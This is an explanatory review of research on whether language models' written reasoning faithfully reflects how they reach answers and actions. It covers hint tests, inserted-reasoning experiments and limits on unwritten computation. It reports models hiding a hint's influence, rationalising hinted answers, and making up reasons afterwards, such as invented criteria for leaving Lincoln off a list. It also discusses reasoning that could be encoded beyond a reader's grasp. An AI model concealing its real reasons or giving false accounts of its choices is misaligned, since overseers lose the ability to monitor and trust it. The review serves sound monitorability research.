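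The model gave this account after it had answered, so the account can't have helped produce the answer. Barez and colleagues nevertheless list the case among their examples of unfaithful chain of thought. A ReAct thought, by contrast, comes before the action. If Haiku had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, those words would have been input to its later passes, and carrying might have become part of the actual method. The case applies more directly to the explanation an agent gives when a user asks afterwards why it called a tool.

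In another case from the same work, the reasoning did come first. Haiku had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and the prompt added that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The attribution graph indicates that it worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. When the problem required only the square root of 64, Haiku correctly computed 8 whatever answer the person suggested.

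So reasoning written before an answer can also misrepresent where it came from. The graph shows where 0.8 came from, but not whether the final 4 came from multiplying 0.8 by 5 or directly from the hint. Lindsey and colleagues also note that the prompt was artificial, that they had a clear guess about the result in advance, and that their method can't show why the model attended to the hint.

### Planting a hint

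Attribution graphs are laborious, so most evidence for the narration view comes from a simpler experiment, which works like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, writing its reasoning first.
2. The experimenter picks a different option and adds a hint that points to it, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. The model answers the hinted question, again writing its reasoning first.
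4. If the answer hasn't moved to the hinted option, the experimenter sets the case aside.
5. If it has moved, a judge (usually another language model) reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The score is the fraction of answers that changed to the hinted one for which the reasoning text acknowledges the hint. The model answered differently without the hint, so the hint probably caused the change, and a text that doesn't mention it omits a cause of the answer.

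A model that is unsure of an answer may choose the hinted option by chance, so a match doesn't prove that it used the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. The questions are also open-ended, which makes the model unlikely to guess the hinted wrong answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. For one hint, they reordered the options so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, wrote detailed arguments for it when it was wrong, and never mentioned the ordering. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

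Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. James Chua and Owain Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models mention such cues far more often than models without reasoning training. Barez and colleagues report Chua and Evans's figures as 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training.

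### Replications in 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a still higher figure for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%. The study covers 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six hints. Models switched to the option suggested by a text hint 10,276 times. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size.

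Young scored the same texts in two ways. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second used simple rules to search for telltale phrases, and three other models to judge the texts with no matches.

| Source of the hinted answer | Sonnet judge (%) | Rules and three judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9 | 97.3 |
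| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All text hints | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The acknowledgment rate for the professor hint is either about half or nearly 100%, depending on whether merely mentioning the professor counts, so percentages are hard to compare between studies. Young attributes the higher figure for DeepSeek-R1 partly to a broader definition of acknowledgment, and partly to more explicit hints and possible updates to the model. Even so, about one in four of the model's hint-influenced answers did not acknowledge the hint.

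A user who sees only the final answer may miss an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. The simple hint was a wrong answer in a metadata tag. Each model's score was how often it followed the hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose the same answer with no hint. The score was positive for all eleven, from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. If the tests used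 the ordinary interfaces, which return only summaries of some of these models' reasoning, some of the missing mentions may have been in the raw text.

Hints that required calculation gave a different result. One told the model to compute (X + D) mod 4, with A standing for 0, B for 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 and points to option C. For most models, the rate of following such hints without showing the calculation fell close to the baseline, and for GPT-5.5 the excess over the baseline dropped to 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always wrote out the calculation. Scott Emmons and colleagues had reported the same pattern for Gemini models in 2025. They argued that a model has to write a calculation down if it can't complete it in one pass.

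However, the judge applied different standards to the two kinds of hint. For a simple hint, it checked whether the text mentioned or relied on the supplied answer, while for a calculated hint it checked only whether the text performed the calculation. Dhoot and colleagues also can't tell whether a model didn't follow a calculated hint because it couldn't decode it or because working through it made the model less likely to follow it.

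They also used published checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to study how training affects these texts. After supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, the model followed simple hints on 19% of questions, and its texts often included admissions such as "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After further training on preferred responses, it followed hints on only 15% of questions, but the share of those cases in which it concealed the hint's influence rose from 43% to 57%. It tended to rework the problem until it reached the hinted answer, then present that answer as its own. This is one model family, but the pattern fits the claim that training shapes how a model explains an answer separately from how it chooses one.

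Hints are artificial, and the results depend on how experimenters deliver them, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) indicates. But unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for logical inconsistencies in frontier models' answers to ordinary questions. A model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and give reasoning to support each answer.

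### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A text can give some of the reasons that contributed to an answer and omit others. Any readable account of a computation spread across a whole network has to leave out almost everything, so they argue that omitting the hint doesn't by itself make the account false.

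To support this, they ran hint tests, then applied two other measures to the texts that failed. The first replaces the whole text with "..." and counts the original as faithful if the answer changes. In the second, called unlearning, the experimenter adjusts the model's weights to make it less likely to produce one particular reasoning step, then asks for an answer without any reasoning. The text counts as faithful if this changes the answer for at least one step.

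The table shows results for OpenbookQA, a set of science questions. None of the texts mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava used unlearning only on the smaller models. A fifth model, Llama-3-8B, often wrote empty texts.

| Model | Hint | Faithful by replacement | Faithful by unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Professor | 34 of 233 (15%) | 25 of 191 (13%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | Metadata | 39 of 484 (8%) | 52 of 385 (14%) |
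| Llama-3.2-3B | Professor | 16 of 54 (30%) | 32 of 34 (94%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Metadata | 13 of 36 (36%) | 16 of 19 (84%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Professor | 15 of 120 (13%) | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Metadata | 1 of 471 (0.2%) | – |
| Qwen-3-32B | Professor | 31 of 55 (56%) | – |
| Qwen-3-32B | Metadata | 36 of 146 (25%) | – |

In some models, over half of the texts that fail the hint test pass another test. Part of Zaman and Srivastava's point is that results vary too much for any single test to be trusted as the measure of faithfulness. But the replacement test measures only causal dependence, and an answer can depend on an unfaithful text. If the professor's hint leads a model to write a bad argument for option C, and the model then picks C because of that argument, the text passes the replacement test.

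Their judge was also weak, catching only 31% of the texts that acknowledged the hint in 100 cases they labelled by hand. Some of the texts it counted as failures may therefore have acknowledged the hint. They repeated the comparison using only texts with no hint-related words, and the overall pattern held.

### Sampling more than one text

If a model omits the hint only because it has to be selective, Zaman and Srivastava reason, it should mention the hint in some other attempt. Their measure, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k texts does so. They sample 128 responses to each hinted question. If n of them give the hinted answer and c of those n mention the hint, then

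faithful@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k texts drawn from the n all omit the hint. The final score is the average over questions.

With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B's score reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata hint, or a hint that marked the suggested option with black squares, scores barely rose for most models. Qwen-3-32B, the only reasoning model tested, improved its score with all three hints. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

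The rising curves are weaker evidence than they look, because the formula gives a higher score as k grows for any question where some texts mention the hint. If 10 of 100 texts mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is about 0.84. The flat curves may mean only that almost no texts mention those hints. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such different curves are evidence against faithful texts turning up at random, but differences in how often texts mention each hint could also produce them. They also attribute omissions to tight token limits, but faithful@k tests more texts rather than longer ones, and in Chen and colleagues' study the texts that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it. Someone reading an agent's log has only the text from that run, so a disclosure the model might have made in another run doesn't help them.

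Their best argument comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text. Let x be the question, x′ the question with the hint, t the text written without the hint and t′ the text written with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then on average over questions

direct effect = p(x′, t) − p(x, t)

indirect effect = p(x, t′) − p(x, t).

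To test the indirect effect, the model is given the text it wrote after seeing the hint, but not the hint itself, and asked to answer. The texts analyzed didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. Some of these texts stretched the meaning of the question. One reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear of obstacles.

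These texts helped to move the answer, which is good evidence against the claim that they are only narration. But with the metadata hint, the direct effect was usually larger than the effect through the text, and for Qwen-3-32B the text written under that hint made the hinted answer less likely.

The reply does little to weaken the case against reading these texts as full explanations. Barez and colleagues had already allowed that a faithful text need not match the internal computation one for one, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. A model has to compress because it can't write down millions of numerical operations, but it could write "the professor suggested C" in a few words, and in these cases that suggestion changed the answer. When a model instead invents a fact or redefines a term to support C, the text is wrong as well as incomplete.

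## The view that the text is working state, not a description

A thought can change an action and still misdescribe how the model arrived at it, so neither "the reason for the action" nor "a story about the action" describes the thought well. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) suggest treating reasoning text as the state of a computation, meaning the stored information that the next step starts from. For example, a program that adds up a column of figures keeps a running total in a variable. The total affects everything the program does next, but it doesn't describe how the program adds, and including that description wouldn't make the program work better.

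### Notes between memory wipes

Levy and colleagues ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory of the work every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would probably write down partial results, do several steps in your head before writing one, and use abbreviations only you understand. The notes could lead you to the right answer even if a visitor would misunderstand them.

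Each ten-second interval stands for one forward pass. If S(0) is the user's input and M is the model, then

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)),

where ⊕ means appending the new token. Whatever a later pass receives from earlier ones, it receives through S(k). A person's scratchpad supplements a memory, but the model has no other memory between passes.

The analogy understates how much information carries over from one pass to the next. The person at the whiteboard has only the words, but a later pass can also use the hidden states at earlier positions. The formula still holds because the tokens determine those hidden states.

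An agent can also keep state outside the text. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a Python interpreter whose variables persist from one request to the next, so a model could store a table there and use it later without putting it in the context. The claim that only tokens carry state therefore applies to reasoning between tool calls, but not always to the whole agent.

### What a reader can infer from state

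Levy and colleagues illustrate the properties of state with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A function reads the numbers so far, computes the next one and appends it. It gets 42 from 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1, but appends only the 42.

State holds what the next step needs, and different histories can produce the same state. The function could also have computed 42 by multiplying 14 by 3, because another formula gives each Catalan number as a multiple of the previous one, and the written sequence would be identical. So a sentence in an agent's log such as "I compared both notices" is weak evidence that any comparison took place. The model could have written it without comparing anything, and later passes would receive the same words.

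The state is also a discrete snapshot, since each pass works from the text as it stands at that moment. Suppose a model writes "I'll search the notices, because the council announces closures there". The clause beginning "because" did not exist when the model produced "search", so it can't have caused that word, although a person reading the whole sentence could easily take it as the reason. The clause may express something the network had already computed, and it can still affect the tool call that follows.

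State is partial because it needs to contain only what the process requires to continue. Levy and colleagues imagine a function that computes two Catalan numbers per call and writes down only the second. It would write 1, 5 and 42, leaving out half of the sequence. Similarly, cost may have affected an agent's choice of tool even if it never appears in the log. This resembles Zaman and Srivastava's reply that an incomplete text isn't necessarily false, but Levy and colleagues conclude that readers should stop expecting the text to provide an explanation at all.

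Finally, working state only has to be usable by the process that reads it. A function could add 10 to every Catalan number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well. Levy and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise encode something other than reconsidering, in which case a person could understand every word of a thought and still be wrong about what it does.

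On this account, the text is part of the computation, so a researcher who ignores it as commentary will miss part of the process. But most of the computation happens inside M and is never written out, so reading the text can't replace studying the network.

### A scratchpad that works and misleads

In an invented example, an agent checks invoices and can put a payment on hold. It writes:

> Invoice 41 is fine. Invoice 42 is fine, let me double-check. Invoice 43 is fine.

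The agent then holds the payment for invoice 42, which is the right decision because the company paid an identical invoice last month. A reader would assume the agent checked 42 twice, found nothing wrong, and blocked it by mistake.

But suppose training rewarded the model only for holding the right payments, and "let me double-check" happened to appear often before correct holds. The phrase could then have become a signal to hold a payment. If the network detected a duplicate while reading the invoices, it would be likely to write the phrase, and having written it, would be likely to hold the payment. The scratchpad would work even though the word "duplicate" never appeared and the model never did a second check.

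An experimenter could move the phrase to invoice 43 and see whether the hold moves with it. Replacing the phrase with "I'll look at that one again" would then show whether the model responds to the meaning or to the exact wording.

Some evidence suggests that models use words in ways a reader wouldn't guess. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes inserting the same irrelevant tokens into the context for every question. The tokens could improve performance, and the most useful ones differed between models. Their English meaning can't explain this pattern, because they contained nothing about the questions. But this falls far short of showing that models use a private code like the invented flag, which stores a particular fact for later use.

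### Numbers that work like variables

The comparison with variables is most exact in arithmetic. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small Qwen model to multiply long numbers and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid. The model began to struggle with three-digit multiplication when it wrote no steps, but was almost always right when it wrote them. It did about as well when the training solutions contained only numbers and symbols, without words such as "carry". Replacing the digits of each intermediate result with a single vector also made little difference to multiplication, although accuracy on one size of grid fell by 9%.

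Zhu and colleagues then changed individual numbers in the working. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7, it wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, as the altered carry required. In another problem, they changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7,967 by 1, a digit of the other number. The next digit changed, but the model's partial product did not. The model had apparently learned to copy a number when multiplying by 1, so it didn't need the working it had just written.

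The second case is an exception to Levy and colleagues' claim that altering the state will change later computation. The model always receives the altered text, but it may not use the part that changed. These experiments also support the idea of state much better than the idea of private meanings, because the model used a 4 in the carry position as a 4. One would expect this from a model trained on a fixed written procedure, but words in ordinary prose have much less definite functions.

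### Inserted reasoning and later explanations

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested reasoning models on ordinary language. They wrote 50 requests for lists of five, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, the models almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein. The researchers then inserted a snippet into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out, and let the model continue as if it had written the snippet itself.

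Half of the snippets contained a hostile reason, that Einstein was human and "I HATE HUMAN". The others contained a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Three models each answered every request 100 times without a snippet and 100 times with each kind, for a total of 45,000 samples. After the runs with a snippet, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. A language model judged whether the answer presented the inserted reason as the tested model's own.

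| Model | Condition | Item still on the list (%) | Inserted reason acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | No snippet | 99.7 | – |
| | Hostile reason | 26.4 | 5.1 |
| | Plausible reason | 43.6 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | No snippet | 99.8 | – |
| | Hostile reason | 8.1 | 17.9 |
| | Plausible reason | 7.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | No snippet | 99.6 | – |
| | Hostile reason | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| | Plausible reason | 13.9 | 14.2 |

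The snippets made the models include the item 56 to 93 percentage points less often, which is strong evidence against the idea that reasoning text is only a description. But when asked why, the models usually gave some other reason, such as representing a range of fields.

The experiment therefore shows that a model can use a text without reporting that it did. The answers depended on the snippet, but the later explanations usually left it out. An observer who read only the explanations might have concluded that the snippet had no effect. The changed lists show that it did, but an observer who hadn't read the explanations might have trusted the model to explain the change.

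The acknowledgment rates probably understate how open the models were about the plausible reasons. Hao and colleagues' 30,000 follow-up answers cover every run with a snippet, including runs where the item stayed on the list and there was no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 dropped the item in only 56.4% of runs with a plausible reason. If all its acknowledgments came from those runs, it acknowledged the reason in about 63% of them. For the hostile reasons, the same correction raises DeepSeek-R1's rate only from 5% to 7%.

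In this experiment, the explanation the model gave afterwards was dishonest, but its reasoning stated the real cause plainly because the researchers had inserted it. Anyone reading the log would have understood the omission. The inserted snippet was also an explicit instruction, so it is a poor guide to how strongly a model responds to the vaguer thoughts it usually writes.

A case study with DeepSeek-R1 shows that the source of an instruction can affect how a model explains its answer. Hao and colleagues put the same hostile text about Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the model's reasoning. Each time, the model left Lincoln off its list of important presidents. When the text was in the user's message, the model replied that the user had asked for the omission. In the other two cases, it made up historical criteria.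 The system prompt had also told the model that its reasoning was private, which may have encouraged it to leave the reason out of its answer.

Hao and colleagues say the models "conceal" the influence. They found that Qwen3-8B's hidden states during the false explanations aligned with a direction associated with sycophancy, with correlations of up to 0.56. But a polite reply to a user who has noticed an omission might well activate that direction anyway, so the alignment is weak evidence of anything like an intention to hide the truth.

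### Giving the computation to an interpreter

Engineers can separate the reasoning from the calculation by having the model write a program that other software runs. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced a version of this for numerical questions in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. The model, mainly OpenAI's Codex, wrote Python with descriptive variable names, and a Python interpreter computed the result. They argued that language models are bad at long calculations. For example, if each of 50 additions has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is below 1%. With a few worked examples in the prompt, Codex averaged 68.9% across seven datasets when it wrote programs and 56.7% when it used chain of thought.

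When the researchers asked for programs without giving examples, the model sometimes wrote its reasoning in comments, which the interpreter ignores. They discouraged this by making the model less likely to produce "#", which begins a comment in Python. Editing the code in a finished program can change its result, but editing the comments cannot.

The benefit could come from writing the reasoning as code or from having Python run it. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these explanations using 40 kinds of problem, including arithmetic, sorting and graph algorithms. Six models solved them in three ways:

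- With reasoning in ordinary language, they got 17.21% right.
- When they wrote a program and worked out its output themselves, they got 17.37% right.
- When Python ran the same programs, 48.84% of the answers were right.

Code alone made no detectable difference. In 33.08% of cases, Python was right and the model's own simulation was wrong, while the reverse happened in 1.61%. The main experiment used fairly weak models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but a smaller test on frontier models gave broadly similar results.

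When a model simulates a program, the code is still working state, and the model may misread it or answer directly from the question, whereas the code determines the result when Python runs it. Levy and colleagues worry that the same words may not be able to both drive a computation efficiently and describe it clearly. A program does both for the step that Python executes, because its instructions drive the interpreter and describe exactly what it does.

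Current agents divide work with tools in the same way. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how Claude can write Python that calls a developer's tools from inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. In one example, a user asks for the five customers who spent the most last quarter. Claude writes a program that queries a database, sorts the rows by revenue and prints the first five. The developer can read the program, see each tool call and check the output. The full results of the query never enter Claude's context, so Claude can't have ranked them itself.

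Even in this example, the log doesn't show all of the computation. Claude's final reply correctly gives the five customers' total revenue as $167,500, but the program never computed that figure, so the model must have added the numbers itself.

A program also doesn't show why the model chose it. In the invoice example, a program might compare invoice numbers with those of invoices the company paid last month. Because the program runs outside the network, an auditor could see exactly why it flagged invoice 42, and could run it again with a different number. But the code wouldn't show why the model compared numbers rather than amounts, or why it decided to look for duplicates, because those decisions were made inside the network. *Logic-LM* (2023), which passes logic problems to a symbolic solver, guarantees faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct", and the language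 model writes that formulation.

### Can the view be tested?

The state view can seem compatible with any result. If editing a thought changes the action, its supporters can say the thought was state. If the action stays the same, they can say the model had the information elsewhere or never used that part. If the model uses the words in their ordinary sense, the state happens to be in English, and if it doesn't, the model has its own encoding. Levy and colleagues offer a conceptual framework and research questions rather than an experiment, so they don't have to predict which of these outcomes will occur.

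One difficulty is that the view combines three claims of very different strength. The first is that the model's next step depends on the tokens so far. This follows from how these models work, and no experiment on thoughts is likely to overturn it. The second is that the words could mean something different to the model, and the Catalan example is enough to show that this is possible. The third is that the words often do differ from their ordinary meaning in practice. This is the claim that matters to someone reading logs, and Levy and colleagues have much less evidence for it. They also state flatly that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation, but the studies they cite show only that the text is sometimes incomplete or misleading.

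There are good reasons to expect the text to have its ordinary meaning much of the time. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) argues that training on human writing gives a model a "natural language prior", so what it writes between steps should make sense to people, though this isn't guaranteed. Levy and colleagues similarly consider whether an elaborate code might go against the patterns in the training text or take extra computation. The +10 code works because someone designed it, and it's not obvious why training would produce one if plain numbers work.

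Several of the experiments fit this view. When Hao and colleagues inserted a snippet about avoiding Einstein, the models tended to avoid Einstein, and Mouseli and Moayedi's agent acted on the facts in swapped thoughts. Tong and colleagues had models translate their programs into English and then answer questions with the translation in the prompt. The translations helped about as much as the models' original reasoning in English, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from a code hidden in the original wording. But the translator belonged to the same model family, so it might have preserved cues that a person would miss.

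Evidence from inside the models is less decisive. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares models' attention to their reasoning with their attention to the same sentences in random order. Attention differed by 7 to 19 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 to 15 for Qwen3-8B, which suggests that these models process the text's content and not just its position. A third model showed no such sensitivity to order. But a model can attend to a sentence without its answer depending on it, and the paper describes some of Qwen3-8B's reasoning as decorative even though the model attends to it.

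Paraphrasing tests this more directly. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, training a model on paraphrased versions of Claude's reasoning did not hurt the model's performance, so the exact wording seems to have mattered little. A reader proposed a stronger test in a comment, in which another model paraphrases each passage while Claude is still reasoning, and Claude continues from the paraphrase. An early attempt at this reduced performance, but the interruption may have caused the loss, because asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%.

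The strongest evidence against the claim about private meanings would come from a version of this test that avoids the disruption. It would have to show that paraphrases leave an agent's actions unchanged, while small changes of meaning alter them as a reader would predict. In the invoice example, rewording "let me double-check" would make no difference, but adding that invoice 42 is a duplicate would make the agent more likely to hold it. The case against the claim would be stronger if reasoning from one model helped an unrelated model equally well, since the second model wouldn't share the first one's private code. If the claim is wrong, people should also be able to identify which earlier sentences led to a later step. Levy and colleagues cite evidence that readers currently fail at this, which counts in favour of their view.

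## How much reasoning can a model do without writing it down?

How much a written thought can affect an agent's action depends partly on how much the model can compute in a single forward pass. A pass can do many calculations in parallel, but its fixed number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another. If choosing an action takes more sequential steps than one pass allows, some of the intermediate results have to go through the text, and an agent that writes nothing will choose worse actions. The model may not need the text when one pass is enough, because it may select the action before it writes a thought.

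### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups labeled A to E stand in a row, and each instruction swaps the cups in two positions.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | A C B D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | A C E D B |

A model that writes down the row after each instruction only has to do one swap at a time, because the latest row already includes the effect of the earlier swaps. If it has to answer immediately, it must combine all the swaps within its layers. The order of the swaps matters, so it can't just count how often each instruction appears. For example, doing the second swap before the first would have given C A B D E instead of B C A D E.

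However, a model could take fewer steps by combining the instructions in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. This works because two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement, which the model can work out without knowing where the cups started. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 swaps would take 10 rounds instead of 1,000 steps. But longer lists need more rounds, while the number of layers stays the same, so this method will fail in any given model if the list is long enough.

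### What written tokens add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the range of solvable problems grows with the amount of text. Their results concern transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model may write before it answers. If CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve within that limit, then

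TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n). SPACE(t(n) + log n) contains the problems it can solve with memory proportional to t(n) + log n. So a transformer that writes t(n) tokens can solve every problem that a Turing machine can solve in t(n) steps.

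| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
| About log n | At most those a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and some others |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly those a computer can solve in polynomial time |

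Five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so a machine with 120 states can follow the swaps. A transformer can do the same by writing an amount of text proportional to the number of swaps. Without that text, no transformer can handle swap lists of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth may grow with log n, as in the pairing method. A very short text may not help much, since Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens would be useful.

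The positive results show what a transformer could do with ideal weights, but not that training would find those weights. The proofs also use an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. The theory describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so we can't use it to work out whether a particular model needs written reasoning for 10 swaps or for 10,000.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured this for small transformers on a harder version of the puzzle. Each instruction was one of the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess had a 1.67% chance of being right. Models trained to write the running result after every instruction got every answer right on lists of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced these results with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy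 fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

The researchers also trained models to answer without writing any reasoning, with the correct running result at every position as a training target. A model with two layers tracked about the first 8 instructions, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Doubling the number of layers nearly quadrupled the number of instructions tracked, so these models evidently processed more than one instruction per layer.

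A large general-purpose model did much worse without text. He and colleagues rephrased the puzzle as a series of rotations of an object and gave it to Qwen3-32B. With its full reasoning, the model solved 62% of problems with four rotations. Without reasoning, or with filler in its place, no Qwen3 model of any size got more than 3% right. The limit on depth can't explain this, because a specialised model with two layers could track eight instructions. The Qwen models also did equally badly without text on two easier versions of the puzzle, which a fixed-depth circuit can solve at any length. He and colleagues present the result as confirming their theorems, but it is better evidence that these models had learned to do far less in one pass than their architecture allows.

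### Serial depth

Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind quantify the limit on unwritten reasoning in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They rewrite a network as a circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers, and measure its depth, which is the number of operations on the longest path through it. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, since a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. The paper's example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer contributes 2 to the depth, the second 4 and the output 3, for a total of 9.

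They then mark the points where a person could read what the model has produced so far, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the longest path between two such points. Writing more text never raises this depth above that of one pass, because each new token ends one stretch of hidden computation and starts another. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds ranging from 4,490 operations for the smallest version they analysed to 11,662 for the largest. Most of these operations are small pieces of arithmetic, so these figures don't mean the models can do thousands of steps of reasoning.

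Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer, using a slightly different way of counting:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of a hidden state, S is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 64 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 64 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 5,248. Doubling the context would add only 64 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers would double it.

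By this measure, no reasoning model with downloadable weights exceeds 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have increased sequential computation mainly by having models write longer reasoning. This supports the idea that models use the text they write to solve long problems. But the measure depends on a model's design and training method, and Sheffield and colleagues deliberately defined it so that it doesn't change if training makes the text garbled. A low depth means that long chains of computation have to pass through tokens, but a reader may not be able to follow them.

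### Dots, symbols and words

The small transformers in He and colleagues' experiment wrote one symbol for each rearrangement. The models had to write the right symbols, because random ones ruined the answers, but any set of 60 symbols would have worked. The theorems also don't require the text to be faithful or readable. A long sequential task therefore requires tokens that carry intermediate results, but those tokens could in principle be a code that no person understands.

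For some other tasks, extra tokens help even if they carry no information. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed this with small transformers trained from scratch. One task, a version of 3SUM, was to decide whether a list contained three entries that sum to zero. With a row of dots before the answer, the models solved problems that they couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately. A list of 12 entries has 220 possible triples, but each can be checked independently, so the model can do many checks in parallel at the positions of the dots. The final position then only has to detect whether any check succeeded. The dots also helped on a second task, which involved pairs of entries and gave the instructions for decoding the list only at the end.

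The models learned to use the dots only when their training included both examples with dots in place of the working and worked solutions that split the problem into independent checks. Solutions in which each step depended on the one before did not teach them to use the dots. Most human explanations are sequential in this way, so a model wouldn't necessarily learn to use filler from ordinary text. However, irrelevant tokens have since improved the performance of some general-purpose models.

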